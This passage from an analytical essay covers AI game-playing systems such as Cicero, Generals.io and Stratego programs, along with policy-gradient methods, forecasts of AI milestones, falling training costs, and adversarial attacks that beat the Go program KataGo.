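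They also doubted that Cicero's design would transfer to other tasks. A program like AlphaZero could learn Go on a larger board with little extra human work, because it trains entirely on self-play. Cicero would probably need almost complete retraining for a different map, and people would first have to play many thousands of games on it. This undercuts their case for hybrid design, because a structure that works for only one game is weak evidence about AI in general.

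Gwern Branwen, who wrote the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that Cicero depended on resources that had only recently become available, including a language model that would have been among the largest in the world three years earlier. He expected later systems to do without many of the hand-built parts. He also objected that the hybrid view can explain any outcome, because adding hand-built parts can improve almost any large model for a while. He argued that what matters is whether hybrid systems improve faster than larger and simpler ones.

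One piece of his evidence that the filters were dispensable is weak. He said they removed only 15.5 per cent of messages, which is close to how often the strategic-value filter acted, but the nonsense filter alone rejected 53 per cent of candidate messages in the league. Cicero's language model needed a lot of correction, though a better one might not.

Another AI safety researcher replied that both theories could explain Cicero after the fact, so it was not a clear victory for either. That seems right, because Cicero combined a model that was large for its time with an elaborate structure. Its results cannot show how well it would have done with a smaller model or a simpler structure.

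Removing Cicero's parts one at a time and testing each version against people could help answer this question. Meta's simulations can't replace that test, because the simulated opponents cooperated with whoever wrote the most.

The other experiment would enter a current general model in a league like Cicero's, with a simple harness and no planner. If it matched Cicero's 25.8 per cent against similar opponents, Gwern's prediction would have come true. If it fell well short until someone added a planner, Marcus and Davis would have the better case.

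Nobody has published either experiment, but later work gives partial evidence. General models can now negotiate and write orders without special training. Claude Opus 4.6 has also played on a map of ancient China, the kind of change that Marcus and Davis expected to defeat Cicero. This favours Gwern's view on flexibility. But ordinary software still handles the geography in the Diplomacy harness, and DipLLM, the language model trained to choose orders, learned from values that piKL had calculated. Neither result shows that a large model can match Cicero against people without such help.

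### Testing by removal

Ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and measuring the effect, is the strongest test of whether a new part deserves credit for a result. A paper's list of contributions shows only what the researchers believe they added, and a new part may be useless while the result depends on an old one. Obscuro's designers developed a new search for Fog of War chess, but in their ablations performance fell most when they replaced Stockfish, an existing chess engine.

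Testing one part at a time can miss the value of combining parts. For example, DipLLM's two main changes together raised its score by almost three times the sum of their separate gains.

An ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance if, as with Ataraxos, the designers do not retune the system after removing the part. A fairer test would give both versions the same computation and tuning effort. Researchers can also show that a part is unnecessary by building a strong system without it from the start, as they did for Generals.io.

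### Generals.io: a new result by known means

In the two-player version of Generals.io, an online strategy game, players spread across a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's general. They see only their own cells and the neighbouring ones, but they know the opponent's total land and army size. Both players can move every half second, and a game can last hundreds of turns.

Matej Straka and Martin Schmid's first program for the game reached the top 25 of the public rankings. Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that their simulator was too slow to produce enough games, so they gave the program three kinds of help:

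1. It first learned to imitate moves from 16,320 human games.
2. During self-play, it received extra rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, a technique called reward shaping.
3. It trained against a small pool of its own earlier versions, so that it did not adapt to a single opponent.

Straka and colleagues dropped all three in the program they presented in June 2026. They rewrote the simulator to run on graphics processors, and it can now process more than 40 million game turns per second on one chip, up from about 3,500. The new program started from a random network and played only against its current self. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward. Training took seven days on four H200 graphics processors.

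The learning algorithm was also standard. *Policy gradient* methods adjust a network in small steps to make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Straka and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose version from 2017 that limits each step. At their setting, if the program played a good move with a probability of 10 per cent, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 12 per cent in the same round of training.

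Straka and colleagues also gave the program a bonus for keeping its choices random. Apart from a constant, this bonus is the same as a KL penalty for moving away from uniform play, so the program uses much the same technique as Ataraxos. A second penalty, for moving away from the previous policy, would have turned the algorithm into magnetic mirror descent, but they left it out because training was stable without it.

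The program won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time. Against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, it won 32 and lost 18. The second result is less certain (p = 0.032), but the program also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games. This is good evidence that it was superhuman. Part of its advantage may be that it can choose a move every half second without tiring. Straka reports that the program has since fallen to second place, as others build on the published code.

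The researchers still designed some parts of the system themselves. A random network almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so they began training with the generals two to six steps apart and gradually increased the distance. They also chose which facts about earlier turns the program would store.

Their ablations measured three of the design choices:

| Design choice | Comparison | Difference |
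|---|---|---|
| Playing with a running average of the network's parameters | latest parameters from the same three full-size runs | 65 Elo stronger on average from round 4,000, 32 at the end |
| Training only on the most surprising 25 to 75 per cent of moves | training on all moves for 24 hours | 150 to 250 Elo stronger |
| Extra rewards for land and armies | rewards for winning and losing only | 150 Elo stronger after 24 hours, 90 after 48 |

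The final program used the first two. Averaging the parameters takes almost no extra computation, and a program with a lead of 32 Elo wins about 55 per cent of games. Training on selected moves helped mainly by making each round faster. The programs learned about equally well over the same number of games, whereas Ataraxos had also learned more per game.

The third row is more surprising, because the extra rewards that Straka and colleagues dropped made the smaller test programs stronger. Straka had reported, based on an earlier test, that these rewards eventually harmed training. The later results suggest that their benefit shrinks with time. The final program trained on roughly ten times as much play as the test programs and became superhuman without the extra rewards, so it did not need them to reach that level. Nobody knows whether it would have been stronger with them. The researchers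 also did not test what human games or a pool of opponents would have added to the new program.

Sokota and colleagues had described the schedule for reducing regularization and the learning rate as critical to Ataraxos. Three different schedules worked about equally well in Generals.io, though the researchers tried each only once. They suspect that the range of values matters more than the exact path through that range.

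### Plain policy gradients against specialised methods

Many researchers had assumed that hidden-information games needed algorithms designed for equilibrium, because naive self-play can go round in circles. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that assumption. They compared PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third general policy gradient method with DeepNash's R-NaD and three other specialised methods:

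- NFSP repeatedly learns the best response to an average of its past policies, an approach called fictitious play.
- PSRO keeps a growing collection of policies, finds the best way to mix them, and adds a best response to that mixture.
- ESCHER is a version of CFR for neural networks.

The comparison covered Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have 6 to 27 million information sets, but the researchers wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes. In each game, they tried 50 settings for each of the seven methods, with three runs per setting, then gave the best five settings ten new runs each, for a total of 7,000 runs.

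None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO in most. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the weakness of the specialised methods went unnoticed partly because the field lacked software to test them rigorously.

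Sokota had also helped invent magnetic mirror descent, so the researchers had a stake in the outcome. They gave every method the same number of trials, but the general methods may have had an advantage because they started from a regularization setting that had already worked for magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph and colleagues say their result supports a hypothesis but does not prove it. Four of the five games are similar, every run stopped after 10 million steps, and dozens of newer variants of the specialized methods remain untested.

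The general approach now has some theory behind it. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) proves that regularized policy gradients can reach equilibrium in such games. But Fan and Farina note that neither PPO nor their improved version of it has a general convergence proof when a neural network represents the policy.

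Their experiments also show that standard PPO can be improved. Their method added only about 5 per cent to the computation and outperformed versions of PPO and similar algorithms that were already tuned well enough to beat the results Rudolph and colleagues had reported. Their poker program narrowly beat Slumbot, by 33 mbb per hand over a million hands with a stated uncertainty of 19, and they do not consider the win decisive. The new algorithm is still a policy gradient method, so the results support the general approach while showing that algorithmic details matter.

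Other studies are less favourable to magnetic mirror descent. *GARIP* (2026) compares methods at their default settings in Leduc, the miniature poker game. After 3,000 rounds, exploitability was 0.55 for magnetic mirror descent, 0.23 for R-NaD, 0.116 for CFR and 0.074 for *GARIP*'s own method, which uses a moving average as its reference. Magnetic mirror descent probably did poorly because its magnet stayed too strong. It had roughly matched CFR in earlier tests that weakened the magnet during training. Tuning can therefore determine which method looks better.

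*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, reports that under policy gradient training the latest policy circles the equilibrium and only the average over time converges. It also finds that the method is sensitive to the learning rate. In a related game with three rounds of bidding, *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) reports that one policy gradient method stopped improving at an exploitability of about 0.37. NFSP did much worse, with its exploitability falling only from 1.83 to 1.16 in 300,000 games. The game is small enough for exact CFR, which is guaranteed to converge, so there is little reason to prefer a policy gradient method there.

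Rudolph and colleagues also compared only methods that learn without search. *BluffJAX* (2026) includes ReBeL, which does search. Versions of NFSP built on PPO and another general algorithm usually failed to break even against the test opponent, despite training on twice as many samples as ReBeL. This is further evidence against NFSP, but it also suggests that search can still be worth its extra complexity. Learning a model of the game may help too. *NashDreamer* added a learned model to magnetic mirror descent, which lowered its approximate exploitability from 0.83 to 0.61 in one of two test games but made no clear difference in the other.

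Games are also challenging when useful situations are hard to reach. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) point out that the games in earlier comparisons require little exploration. They built versions of simple card games in which a player must walk across a grid to carry out each choice. Policy gradients learned these games much better when some training games began from positions that competent players had already reached.

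Starting training games in the middle can distort what players should believe about hidden information. If most of the saved poker positions contain strong hands, for example, the program may learn to fold too often in the real game. Lanier and colleagues reduce this problem by telling the network whether each game began normally or from a saved position. After training, they use only the policy for normal starts. Straka and colleagues had solved a similar exploration problem by moving the generals closer together, so even the simplest successful method needed some help finding useful positions to learn from.

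## What the results say about the pace of progress

Straka and colleagues beat the best Generals.io players without a new algorithm, so counting new algorithms is a poor way to judge how fast AI is improving. Better measures are whether results came earlier than people predicted, how quickly their cost fell, and how many different games one system can play.

### Forecasts and outcomes

When Noam Brown started work on Diplomacy in 2019, he thought success would take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). It took three years. Brown recalled this forecast after Cicero had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than one written down in 2019 would be.

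In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast published as a blog post in 2021, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that programs would match human experts at Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls most of the post accurate but lists Diplomacy among the exceptions, since Cicero arrived in late 2022.

Kokotajlo had also predicted that developers would do this by building a giant model trained on text and images into what he called a bureaucracy. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explains that he meant several agents that call on one another and review one another's work. Cicero used a fairly small model connected by hand to other networks. It came earlier than he had predicted, before the technology he thought it would need was available, which suggests that Diplomacy required less than he had assumed.

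The best record of forecasts comes from a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. Its milestones included playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker and beating the best players of StarCraft II, a war video game in which players see only the areas near their own forces. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* gives median forecasts of four years for poker and six for StarCraft. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored only the answers of participants who named a date for a given probability, and their medians were three years for poker and five for StarCraft. Other participants gave a probability for a given date, a wording that often produces later forecasts.

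AI reached the poker milestone on time or slightly early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists 2019, the year of Pluribus, as both the predicted and the actual date. Counting Pluribus is a little generous, because it played at a table of six and never entered a tournament.

The StarCraft milestone came late, at least under the survey's definition, which required a program to beat the best humans at least half the time while seeing only a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a very high ranking in 2019. Rethink Priorities at first counted the milestone as met, but reversed its decision after a reader pointed out that AlphaStar had beaten Serral, one of the world's best players, only when Serral played under heavy restrictions.

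| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: poker | 2016 | 2019 or 2020 | 2019 |
| Survey: StarCraft II | 2016 | 2021 or 2022 | not met by February 2023 |
| Brown: Diplomacy with messages | 2019 | about 2029 | 2022 |
| Kokotajlo: Diplomacy at expert level | 2021 | 2025 | 2022, if Cicero counts as expert |

The median predicted dates for four of the survey's game-playing milestones had passed by the time Rethink Priorities scored them. AI had met the poker milestone but not the ones for StarCraft, the mobile game Angry Birds, and learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play. Across all 32 milestones, the researchers had expected AI to meet about nine, and it met ten. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics.

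Rethink Priorities also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The experts scored 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time, though the scoring method counted somewhat against them. As a group, they had the overall pace about right, since stretching all their dates by half would have worsened the score to 0.26 and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

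More recently, forecasters have underestimated how fast general models would improve. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panels to predict the longest task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May.

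### Faster progress or an easier task?

When a task is solved earlier than forecast, researchers may be advancing faster than the forecaster thought, or the task may need less work. If the time a task takes equals the work it needs divided by the speed of progress, then the errors in these two estimates multiply to 10/3, or about 3.3, in Brown's case. Most of the error should come from whichever quantity the forecaster knew less about.

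Suppose a forecaster's estimate of speed could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the estimate of the work by a factor of 3. If both errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with these factors as one standard deviation, the share of the surprise that belongs to speed is

(ln 1.5)² / [(ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²] = 0.16 / (0.16 + 1.21) = 0.12

Since 3.3 to the power of 0.12 is about 1.15, the forecaster should conclude that progress is 15 per cent faster than expected and that Diplomacy took only about 35 per cent of the expected work.

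If ten unrelated tasks all come early by the same factor, the share for speed rises to 1.64 / (1.64 + 1.21) = 0.58, and the forecaster should conclude that progress is about twice as fast as expected. Overestimating the difficulty of all ten by the same amount would be a strange coincidence, whereas faster progress would affect all of them.

These inputs are made up, but it is usually harder to judge how much work an unsolved problem needs than how fast a field is moving. Cicero's early arrival is therefore mainly evidence about how much work Diplomacy needed. The 2016 survey is closer to the many-task case. AI did not reach the survey's game milestones early as a group, but it did reach the writing milestones early, so it is reasonable to credit part of Cicero's success to unexpectedly fast progress in language models.

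### From "fire alarm" to no update

People who agreed about how Cicero worked drew very different conclusions from it. One blogger, who followed AI as a hobby, had promised to "pull my fire alarm" when a program reached human level at Diplomacy with messages. After Meta's announcement, the blogger moved investments into AI stocks and gave even odds that AI could do the blogger's job by 2030. The blogger thought Cicero combined existing parts without any fundamentally new idea, and was alarmed that such a system could make a plan, discuss it in English and revise it reliably enough to beat most people.

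Lawrence Chan saw the same lack of new ideas as a reason for calm. He slightly raised his opinion of small language models and slightly lowered his estimate of how hard Diplomacy was. But he expected someone to replace Cicero's specialised parts with a more general model within a year or two. Nobody has yet shown that a general model can match Cicero against people, so his forecast was too optimistic, or at least is still unproven.

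Gwern Branwen wasn't surprised either, but for the opposite reason. He had written in June 2020 that Diplomacy with messages could not be much harder than the version without them, given how fast language models were improving. He saw Cicero as one more case of experts underestimating deep learning. Kokotajlo himself acknowledged that things were moving a bit faster than he had expected.

Academic reactions fell in between. Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who had also worked on Diplomacy, called the results spectacular. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the University of Southern California, thought the work was important but questioned how much the dialogue had contributed. An article in The Conversation called Cicero a breakthrough for combining negotiation with strategy, but stressed that it was not superhuman.

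People mainly disagreed about how to interpret a surprising result from familiar techniques. One commenter argued that Cicero was not an advance in capabilities, just another surprising use of existing ones. Another asked whether general intelligence might also turn out to be a surprising use of existing capabilities. The second commenter had a point, because each such surprise weakens the case that the next goal needs a breakthrough. But building Cicero took a large team three years and more than 100,000 human games, and it could play only Diplomacy. It gave people reason to expect earlier success on tasks with similar data and effort behind them, but much less reason to revise their expectations for AI as a whole.

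### A 500-fold fall in cost

Sokota and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of training Ataraxos through self-play was about 1/500 of DeepNash's. If the cost fell at a constant rate over *t* years, it fell by a factor of roughly 500^(1/*t*) each year.

DeepNash played its official games in April 2022, and Ataraxos finished its match with Niemeijer before August 2025, about 3.25 years later. The ratio of 500 works out to a factor of 6.8 per year over 3.25 years, or 7.9 per year over exactly three. Because the ratio depends partly on one designer's memory, the table also shows the yearly factor if the ratio is off by a factor of two.

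| Total fall in cost | Years | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 500-fold | 3.25 | 6.8-fold |
| 500-fold | 3 | 7.9-fold |
| 250-fold | 3 | 6.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 3 | 10-fold |

An error in the ratio therefore matters less than it might seem. Learning from fewer examples accounts for about 100-fold of the 500-fold fall, or 4.6-fold a year over three years. Chips, smaller networks and better code account for the remaining fivefold, or 1.7-fold a year.

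A more serious weakness is that the comparison has only two programs, which cannot show whether the cost fell steadily or all at once. The learning rule behind Ataraxos dates from 2022, the same year as DeepNash, so a much cheaper program may have been possible long before 2025. DeepMind was also trying to build a strong player rather than to keep costs down. People calculate a rate from this pair because the fall was so striking, so that rate probably overstates what is typical.

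Ataraxos is also stronger than DeepNash, which biases the estimate in the other direction. It presumably passed DeepNash's level before its training ended, so the cost of training a program to that level fell by more than 500-fold. Nobody can measure how much more, because DeepNash no longer runs.

A single game might also be unusual. Hanabi provides some evidence that it isn't, since Sokota and colleagues report that their two-player Hanabi program used about a hundredth of the compute that the previous record holder used. But the same team built it with the same techniques, so it is not much of an independent check.

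### How language models compare

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model has fallen 13-fold a year. For the research group Epoch AI, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score at a given time, counting both how much text the model has to produce and the price of that text. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the five benchmarks, two of which, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles, are based on games.

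On these game puzzles, the cost fell by 39 to 43 per cent a quarter, or seven- to tenfold a year. The Stratego estimate is in the same range, but this may well be a coincidence, because Epoch AI measured what customers pay for answers from a finished model, while the Stratego figure is the cost of training a program.

Epoch AI's data also show why a single annual rate can mislead. The cost of matching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. A comparison that starts with the first program to reach some level, such as DeepNash, may therefore cover the period when the cost falls fastest.

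Other methods show much slower price declines for language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models produce enough extra text to cancel out the lower price per word.

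These results are compatible because Epoch AI assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which real customers rarely do. The price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance is the better measure of technical progress, provided developers have not trained their models specifically for the test. Zhu's results are a reason for caution about that condition, because leaving out benchmarks with signs of such training hardly changed the ranking of the models but changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with 0.73.

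### One game or many

Dates and costs don't show how widely a system's abilities apply. Ataraxos is the name of four separately trained programs, and the one that beat Niemeijer at Stratego cannot play dou dizhu. Each new game needs a simulator, a training run and usually some changes to the settings. The techniques have become more general since Libratus, but each finished program still plays only one game.

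A general language model can attempt any game described to it, but the poker matches against GTO Wizard AI showed that this breadth has come with weaker play and higher costs. General models have also taken time to beat games that children can finish. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the video game Pokémon Red for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps.

Poker and Diplomacy are also imperfect tests of breadth, because the models were trained on a lot of text about both. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, avoids this problem by using small turn-based games made for the test. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how efficiently it does this compared with people. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that humans could solve every game and that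 the leading models scored below 1 per cent.

By November, the leading models had closed most of that gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The roughly 30-point difference between Astra's scores is another example of how much a harness can affect results.

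This is stronger evidence of fast general progress than any of the specialised game programs provide, because it took only eight months and happened on games that the models could not simply have learned from descriptions in their training data. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles after the release, but a model still has to work out each new game for itself. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when AI could do well at any random computer game was 2026. ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than most commercial ones, so the result does not settle whether that forecast was right, but the forecast no longer looks too optimistic.

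ARC-AGI-3 leaves out some of what makes poker and Diplomacy hard, because its games have no opponents who bluff or allies who might break a promise. A model could score 100 per cent on it and still play poker in a way that opponents can exploit.

### Who bothers to try

The date of a milestone is a poor measure of progress if it mainly depends on when someone decided to work on the problem. Gwern argued that this was true of both Diplomacy and Stratego. He wrote that few people care about either game, so forecasters should mainly ask whether a capable group will bother to work on it. He was more surprised that Facebook had paid for the Diplomacy research for so long than that it had worked. The Angry Birds milestone may have stayed unmet partly because no leading lab made it a priority.

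The objection is largely right about dates, but a success in 2022 still proves that the task was possible by then. If lack of interest delayed that success, the underlying progress came even earlier. Falling costs also make the decisions of a few companies less important, since university researchers could afford to train Ataraxos. The problem is smaller still for general models, because testers can run every new release on the same benchmark whether or not its developer cares about the game.

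Research groups rarely report their failed attempts at a game, so the published record makes success look more likely than it was. Nobody knows what share of serious attempts at Diplomacy or Stratego failed.

Lists of milestones drawn up before the outcomes are known largely avoid this bias. Rethink Priorities, for example, counted ten of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones as met by 2023 and 22 as unmet. Public leaderboards also include the models that lose. Unpublished failures would not change the fact that Ataraxos beat Niemeijer, but they would still matter for predicting whether the next project will succeed.

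### Formats that favour machines

Cicero's league had five-minute turns and anonymous players. According to the article in The Conversation, Cicero had an unfair advantage because a program can easily hold six conversations at once. AlphaStar faced a similar complaint. Its first version received the exact positions of its units directly from the game, while people had to find them on a screen. DeepMind later gave it a camera view and limited how fast it could act.

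Such advantages weaken the claim that a program is better than people, but they matter less when measuring the pace of progress if the format stays the same. In demonstration games at the Stratego world championships, DeepNash won 68 per cent in 2023 and Ataraxos won 95 per cent in 2025. The comparison is rough because the programs did not face exactly the same opponents, but any general advantage the format gives machines would have helped both.

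Some formats also favour the human. Vincent de Boer, who had worked on DeepNash, thought Ataraxos had a large handicap because only Niemeijer could adapt to his opponent. That match is much harder than Cicero's league to dismiss as the product of a format that favoured the program.

### Losing to a trick

The most serious challenge to the idea of superhuman play comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

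The attacking program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attacking program did not play Go well in general. People can learn the trick too. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

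Go has no hidden information, so hidden information can't explain this weakness. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, and a player that never sets such traps gets little practice at escaping them. Ataraxos also learned from self-play, so it may have similar weaknesses that Niemeijer's 20 games were too few to reveal.

KataGo still beats the best human players at ordinary Go, and the attack depended on training against KataGo itself over a very large number of games. Measures of ordinary playing strength therefore remain valid evidence that programs have improved quickly.

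Robustness has improved much more slowly. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including training the program against adversarial attacks and changing the design of its network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Go programs had been stronger than any human for about eight years by then, but researchers still could not make one that reliably withstood an opponent built to beat it.
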